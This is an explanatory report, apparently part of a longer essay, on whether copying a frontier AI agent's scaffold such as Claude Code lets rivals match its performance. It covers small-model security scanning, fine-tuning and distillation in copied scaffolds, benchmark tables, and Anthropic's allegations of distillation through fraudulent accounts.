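Hidden computation probably explains little of what a copied scaffold lacks. OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models that spend more computation on each answer, and a copier can't see how they do it. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the Pro versions score only 0.5 to 1.6 points higher on the index than the standard versions, well within the margin of error.

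Other evidence suggests the gap is wider than four months. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. This may be because open developers tune their models more for public benchmarks. Closed labs also don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results that show gaps of six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly. However, some open developers may have narrowed the gap by distilling closed models.

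### Can a good system make up for a small model?

AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair security flaws, thinks the lasting advantage in this work is "the system, not the model". Fort made this argument for the company in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, a reply to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software.

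Fort gave small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, found the more straightforward flaw. One small open model reproduced the full public analysis of a subtler flaw, but another classified the code as sound. No model was best at everything. Fort argues that cheap models can therefore scan all of a project's code, while an expensive one has to guess where to look. AISLE has also used a range of models to find more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects.

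Fort acknowledges that the models did not have to search for the relevant function, because he isolated it first, "as a well-designed discovery scaffold would do". He also accepts that none of the models found Mythos's solution to the hardest step in turning a flaw into a working attack.

A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported the flaw after the code had been fixed. Fort tested six models three times each on the fixed version, and they recognised it as safe in 6 of 18 attempts. Only one model was right every time. False alarms are a serious problem for the plan to scan everything. If a project has 10,000 functions and one dangerous flaw, a model that wrongly flags 1% of the sound functions produces about 100 false alarms for that one discovery. Sorting through them may require a better model.

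Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested whether models could find flaws without being shown the relevant function. Semgrep, which sells security tools, gave five models whole files containing two of the same flaws, with eight attempts per model and file. None of the 80 attempts produced a complete and correct finding, and only three named the right function as the main problem. The models did far better when they received only the relevant function. On the simpler flaw, the three closed models went from identifying it correctly in 2 of 24 attempts to all 24.

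This answers Fort's experiment well but his argument less well. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also struggled with whole files, so the test doesn't show that a larger model solves the search problem. Semgrep also used one simple prompt and no agent loop, whereas Anthropic had let Mythos form guesses and test them. Semgrep itself concludes that models do better when ordinary software first picks out suspicious places in the code, a step that belongs to the scaffold.

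The evidence since then is mixed. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review of the dispute, notes that Mythos found only one minor flaw in the widely used program cURL, while Firefox and Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite. It concludes that more data is needed. By its own account, AISLE later matched Anthropic in one release cycle of the operating system FreeBSD, with three published flaws each. The six-to-seven-month lag that Epoch AI found in cybersecurity suggests that the model still matters there, but Epoch AI's benchmarks don't include a system like AISLE's.

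To settle the question, someone would have to run Mythos and a small model in the same system, on the same complete projects and without hints, then count the confirmed flaws and false alarms. AISLE's record makes it plausible that a specialised system can get frontier-level results from widely available models, but those models included Anthropic's, so the record doesn't show that small ones are enough. AISLE's system also depends on security expertise the company built over a year of work on real projects, and a copy of a general coding scaffold such as Claude Code would not contain that expertise.

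## What if the copier trains its own model in the copied scaffold?

A copier who controls a model's weights can train the model to work well in the copied scaffold. In supervised fine-tuning, a stronger model works through many tasks in the scaffold, and the copier trains their own model to predict each step of the successful trajectories. In reinforcement learning, the copier's model learns from its own attempts instead.

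Either way, the copier still has to find the tasks, the automatic checks and the computing power, so this route mostly helps a company that could already train a decent coding model.

### Learning from 576 attempts in Claude Code

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tried the supervised version with Claude Code. They didn't need its source code, because they wrote a program that intercepts the scaffold's requests, translates them and passes them to a different model. GLM-4.7, a strong open-weight model, then worked on real GitHub issues in Claude Code, planning each fix before carrying it out. The researchers kept the 576 trajectories in which the repair worked and trained Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller model, on them.

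The table gives Qwen's pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, first when it starts work directly and then when it writes a plan first.

| Scaffold | No plan: before → after training | Own plan: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.0.76 (used for training) | 42.8% → 52.8% | 48.2% → 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% → 47.6% | 47.4% → 49.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% → 39.2% | 37.2% → 42.4% |

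Without a plan, Qwen gained 10 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, where the gain could easily be chance. It did better in OpenCode than in Claude Code before training, but worse afterwards. The training also carried over to a later release, Claude Code 2.1.73, where the trained model solved 54.6% of the tasks without a plan.

Thangarajah and colleagues think Qwen learned Claude Code's way of planning, such as how to divide the work and when to stop exploring and start editing. But Qwen was learning from GLM, a stronger model, so some of the gain may have come from GLM's skill at repairing software. They acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Training another copy of Qwen on GLM's attempts in a plain scaffold would help show how much Claude Code itself contributed.

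### How training ties a model to a scaffold

Thangarajah and colleagues also measured the SWE-bench Verified pass rates of four models that other developers had tuned for software repair, and of the two base models those four came from.

| Model | Training data | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Base model | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
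| SWE-Lego | OpenHands | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | Other | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | Mixed formats | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Base model | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | OpenHands | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The Nebius model, tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode, mainly because OpenCode couldn't parse its tool calls, a problem that a small translation program might fix. The base models' scores differed by at most 21 points between scaffolds, and Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the larger differences.

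The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The untuned Qwen3-32B solved only 29% of tasks, so it couldn't have lost 44 points. In proportion, it lost 72% of its best score in mini-SWE-agent, a larger drop than two of the three models tuned from it had in their worst scaffolds. Also, the tuned models' OpenHands scores are published figures, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other tests on those models themselves.

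The same table can also be read more favourably for a copier, because training for one scaffold usually helped in the others too, though often by less. Outside OpenHands, the tuned models beat their base models in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the exception came from SWE-Lego's formatting problem in OpenCode.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) supports this with much more data. Alibaba's Qwen team collected trajectories in six scaffolds, including Claude Code. More training on trajectories from one scaffold steadily improved results in that scaffold but carried over only weakly to others. Training on SWE-agent trajectories helped moderately in OpenHands, but training on OpenHands trajectories helped little in SWE-agent.

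Training a small model in a scaffold can make it worse at coding outside that scaffold. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested models on writing missing methods in Django, a web framework, with and without the SWE-agent scaffold. Tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for SWE-agent raised its score in the scaffold from 0 to 24.5 but lowered its score without the scaffold from 52.9 to 5.9. The tuned 32-billion-parameter model showed no such loss, scoring 66.6 without the scaffold compared with 64.1 for its base model.

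The training method may matter too. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on recorded trajectories with models trained on synthetic practice tasks. Both kinds were tested in MLE-Agent, a scaffold they had not trained in. The fine-tuned 30B model produced a valid submission in 17.7% of cases, and the practice-trained one did so in 83.9%. An agent needs a valid submission to get any score, though a valid submission can still score poorly.

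### When retraining makes a bad scaffold good

If a model does badly in a leaked scaffold, the scaffold may be poor or the model may just be unused to it. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, separate these possibilities with a simple identity:

score = ceiling − mismatch

The ceiling is the best score any model could achieve in the scaffold. The mismatch is how far a particular model falls below that ceiling because it chooses worse actions than an ideal model would. Training a model in a fixed scaffold changes only the mismatch, while changing the scaffold can affect both.

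In the exact version, the score is the reward for finishing tasks minus a penalty for straying from a reference model's behaviour. If π is the model's probabilities for its next action and π\* the ideal ones, then

mismatch = (τ ÷ (1 − γ)) × average KL(π ‖ π\*)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The average covers the situations the model actually reaches, τ sets the size of the penalty, and γ sets how heavily later steps count. The study's title comes from a related result. In an ideally trained model, the log of the ratio of two actions' probabilities is proportional to how much the scaffold favours one over the other, so the weights hold the scaffold's preferences but none of its code.

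Those preferences can be fragile. Mu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on MiniWoB++, a set of simple web tasks, and then reversed the order of the fields in the text that described each page. The information and the best actions stayed the same, so the best achievable success rate did not change, but the model's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. When they instead presented the menu of actions as a list, its success rate was 86.0%. Someone rewriting a scaffold in another language could easily make either kind of change without expecting it to matter.

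The identity also shows when retraining is worthwhile. Suppose a copier's model scores 70% in their current scaffold, which has a ceiling of 80%. A leaked scaffold has a ceiling of 86%, but the model scores only 62% in it at first, a mismatch of 24 points. (These figures are invented, and they treat the score as a pass rate.) The leaked scaffold becomes the better choice once training reduces that mismatch below 86 − 70 = 16 points. In general, the threshold is

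new ceiling − old score = gain in ceiling + old mismatch

Mu and colleagues moved trained models between six scaffolds and continued training in nine cases where the model at first did worse but could, in principle, still beat its old score. All seven moves to a scaffold with a higher ceiling ended in a gain, but the two moves to a lower ceiling didn't. How badly a model did at first was a poor guide to how much it would gain. In one case, they also gave a copy of the model the same amount of extra training in its old scaffold, and the model that had moved still did better.

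A quick trial could therefore lead a copier to reject the scaffold that would have worked best after training. But a 2-billion-parameter model choosing from a complete menu of web actions is very different from a coding agent. For coding agents, nobody can calculate the ceiling. Mu and colleagues estimated it for five scaffolds on only three tasks, using a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in place of the ideal one. Subtracting the estimated mismatch from the estimated ceiling ranked the scaffolds in the same order as Qwen3.5-9B's real accuracy, which ranged from 47.9% to 64.1%. A random order would match one time in 120, although the top two estimates were almost tied.

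The very simple mini-SWE-agent had the highest estimated ceiling, so a more elaborate leaked scaffold doesn't necessarily give a model more to learn. Mu and colleagues didn't retrain the 9B model in any of the five scaffolds, so the threshold remains untested for coding agents.

### Training in several scaffolds

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-S*, trained models in many scaffolds to improve their performance in one. They started with the open-source DeepSeek Harness and had a model edit it into variants that each fixed certain kinds of failure. The scaffolds were therefore versions of one design, not scaffolds from different companies.

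During reinforcement learning, the model attempted each task eight times in the original scaffold. If all eight attempts failed, the model could learn nothing from them, because this form of training compares better and worse attempts at the same task. The model then tried again in eight variants of the scaffold chosen for that task, and training used those attempts instead. The table gives Qwen3.5-4B's average success rates on tasks in everyday apps (AppWorld), software repair (SWE-Gym) and databases (DBBench), always tested in the original scaffold.

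| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 17.5% | 56.9% |
| Original scaffold only | 49.0% | 22.5% | 64.0% |
| Original, with extra attempts after failures | 51.9% | 23.3% | 64.7% |
| Original and Claude Code mixed | 46.7% | 23.3% | 62.8% |
| Harness-S | 56.9% | 28.8% | 71.0% |

Adding Claude Code to the training mix lowered results on two of the three benchmarks compared with training in the original scaffold alone. Harness-S beat extra attempts in the original scaffold by 5 to 6 points, so the variants helped beyond providing extra practice. It seems to have mattered which tasks were used with the variants, because a fixed mixture of the original and four variants did much worse.

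Training put some of what the variants supplied into the model's weights. Before training, running each AppWorld task in the variant that looked most suitable raised the model's success rate by 13.5 points over the original scaffold. After training, doing the same added only 4.6 points. The trained model also beat the other trained versions in Claude Code and OpenClaw, which Harness-S hadn't used, though it scored lower there than in DeepSeek Harness. This suggests that a copier could train a model in a scaffold and then deploy it in a simpler one.

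DeepSeek has trained models in other companies' scaffolds on a large scale. Its report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in several versions of Claude Code, OpenCode, Pi and DeepSeek Harness. Training needed millions of isolated environments running at once, and DeepSeek merged models from different runs to combine what they had learned. The last stage was distillation from more than 40 teacher models.

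On DeepSWE, the finished model solved 74.2% of tasks, compared with 54.4% for its predecessor and 74.0% for Claude Opus 5. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, it solved 31.2% and Opus 5 solved 51.8%. These figures are DeepSeek's own, and they don't show how much the model gained from training in Claude Code, because it also had a different architecture from its predecessor and new pretraining.

DeepSeek tested the model in eight scaffold configurations. Its DeepSWE scores ranged from 65.5% in OpenCode to 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent, with 69.8% in Claude Code and 65.6% in Codex. This spread is much smaller than that of any tuned model in DCAS. Training in a scaffold doesn't predict the order well, since OpenCode was one of the training scaffolds and came last. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model scored 88.0% in Claude Code, again behind mini-SWE-agent (90.3%) and the minimal mode of DeepSeek Harness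 (90.6%).

### Why don't frontier models depend on their own scaffolds?

Training makes small models dependent on a scaffold, but frontier models show no clear advantage in their native ones. This is most likely because their developers train them in many scaffolds, as DeepSeek certainly does. However, Nex-N1 also had mixed training data and still fell to 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent, so variety alone isn't enough to prevent this dependence.

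Model size could also explain part of it. The 7B model tuned for SWE-agent lost most of its ability to work without the scaffold, while the 32B model lost none. But this is only one pair of models, and both are far smaller than a frontier model.

It's also possible that frontier models do fit their native scaffolds better, but that those scaffolds limit their benchmark scores. Claude Code and Codex are mainly for interactive use, so the best possible score with them on unattended tasks might be lower than with a simple loop. That would then cancel out the benefit of the better fit. None of the comparisons of native and neutral scaffolds estimated the two effects separately.

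Choosing between these explanations would require training some copies of a large model in one scaffold and others in several, then testing them all in scaffolds not used in their training. Only the developer can do that with a closed model. Without such a test, it is unclear whether a copier who trains a large model in one leaked scaffold would get something as adaptable as Opus or as narrow as SWE-Lego.

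### Distillation

A copied scaffold gives a model an environment to train in, but in supervised fine-tuning much of the skill comes from the stronger model that produced the trajectories. This is distillation, and it can transfer capability between models, which copying prompts and code can't do.

Early attempts were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Raters judged the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned its confident, well-organised style. They barely improved on tests of knowledge and reasoning, except on tasks the training data covered closely.

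That exception is important for coding agents. Their trajectories concentrate on one kind of work, record the steps as well as the answer, and come with tests that show which attempts succeeded. Training on 576 trajectories from GLM-4.7 raised Qwen's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, where style doesn't affect the score. The result is compatible with the earlier study, because the trajectories came from the same kind of work as the benchmark, and Thangarajah and colleagues tested no other kind.

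In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the code and wrote a plan, which the untrained Qwen model carried out in Claude Code. Qwen's pass rate rose from 42.8% to 57.8%, but Sonnet could take up to 500 turns to explore, so some plans may have contained most of the solution. The trained Qwen model reached 55.8% using its own plans. Training can therefore provide a similar gain without using a frontier model for every task.

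Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude by generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks down the figures.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main targets |
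|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use and coding |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Agentic coding and coordinating tools |

These are one company's allegations against its rivals. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method that frontier labs apply to their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long-running debate about where standard practice ends and fraud begins.

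The alleged volumes are large compared with what DCAS used. Its 576 trajectories contained 36,259 turns, or about 63 each. If an exchange is roughly one turn, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be about four times the DCAS total, and MiniMax's 13 million would make about 200,000 trajectories of that length. These figures don't show how much the rivals' models improved, or how many of the exchanges were good enough to train on.

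If the allegations are right, most of the exchanges were aimed at agentic work and coding, the skills a model needs to work well in a copied scaffold. A company with access to Claude could record it working in Claude Code and train its own model to do the same.

### Decoy tools in the leaked code

Reports on the leaked Claude Code described a defence against this kind of recording: decoy definitions of tools that don't exist. Someone who records Claude Code's traffic collects the decoys along with the real definitions, and a model trained on the recordings may learn to call tools that no scaffold can run. Fan and colleagues' 30B model kept calling tools they had removed, which shows how damaging such calls can be.

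Decoys probably do little against a careful copier. Software can drop any definition that never leads to a successful call, and a copier with the leaked source can look for the code that adds the decoys. Decoys have no effect on someone who runs their own model in a copy of the scaffold, because that person can delete them.
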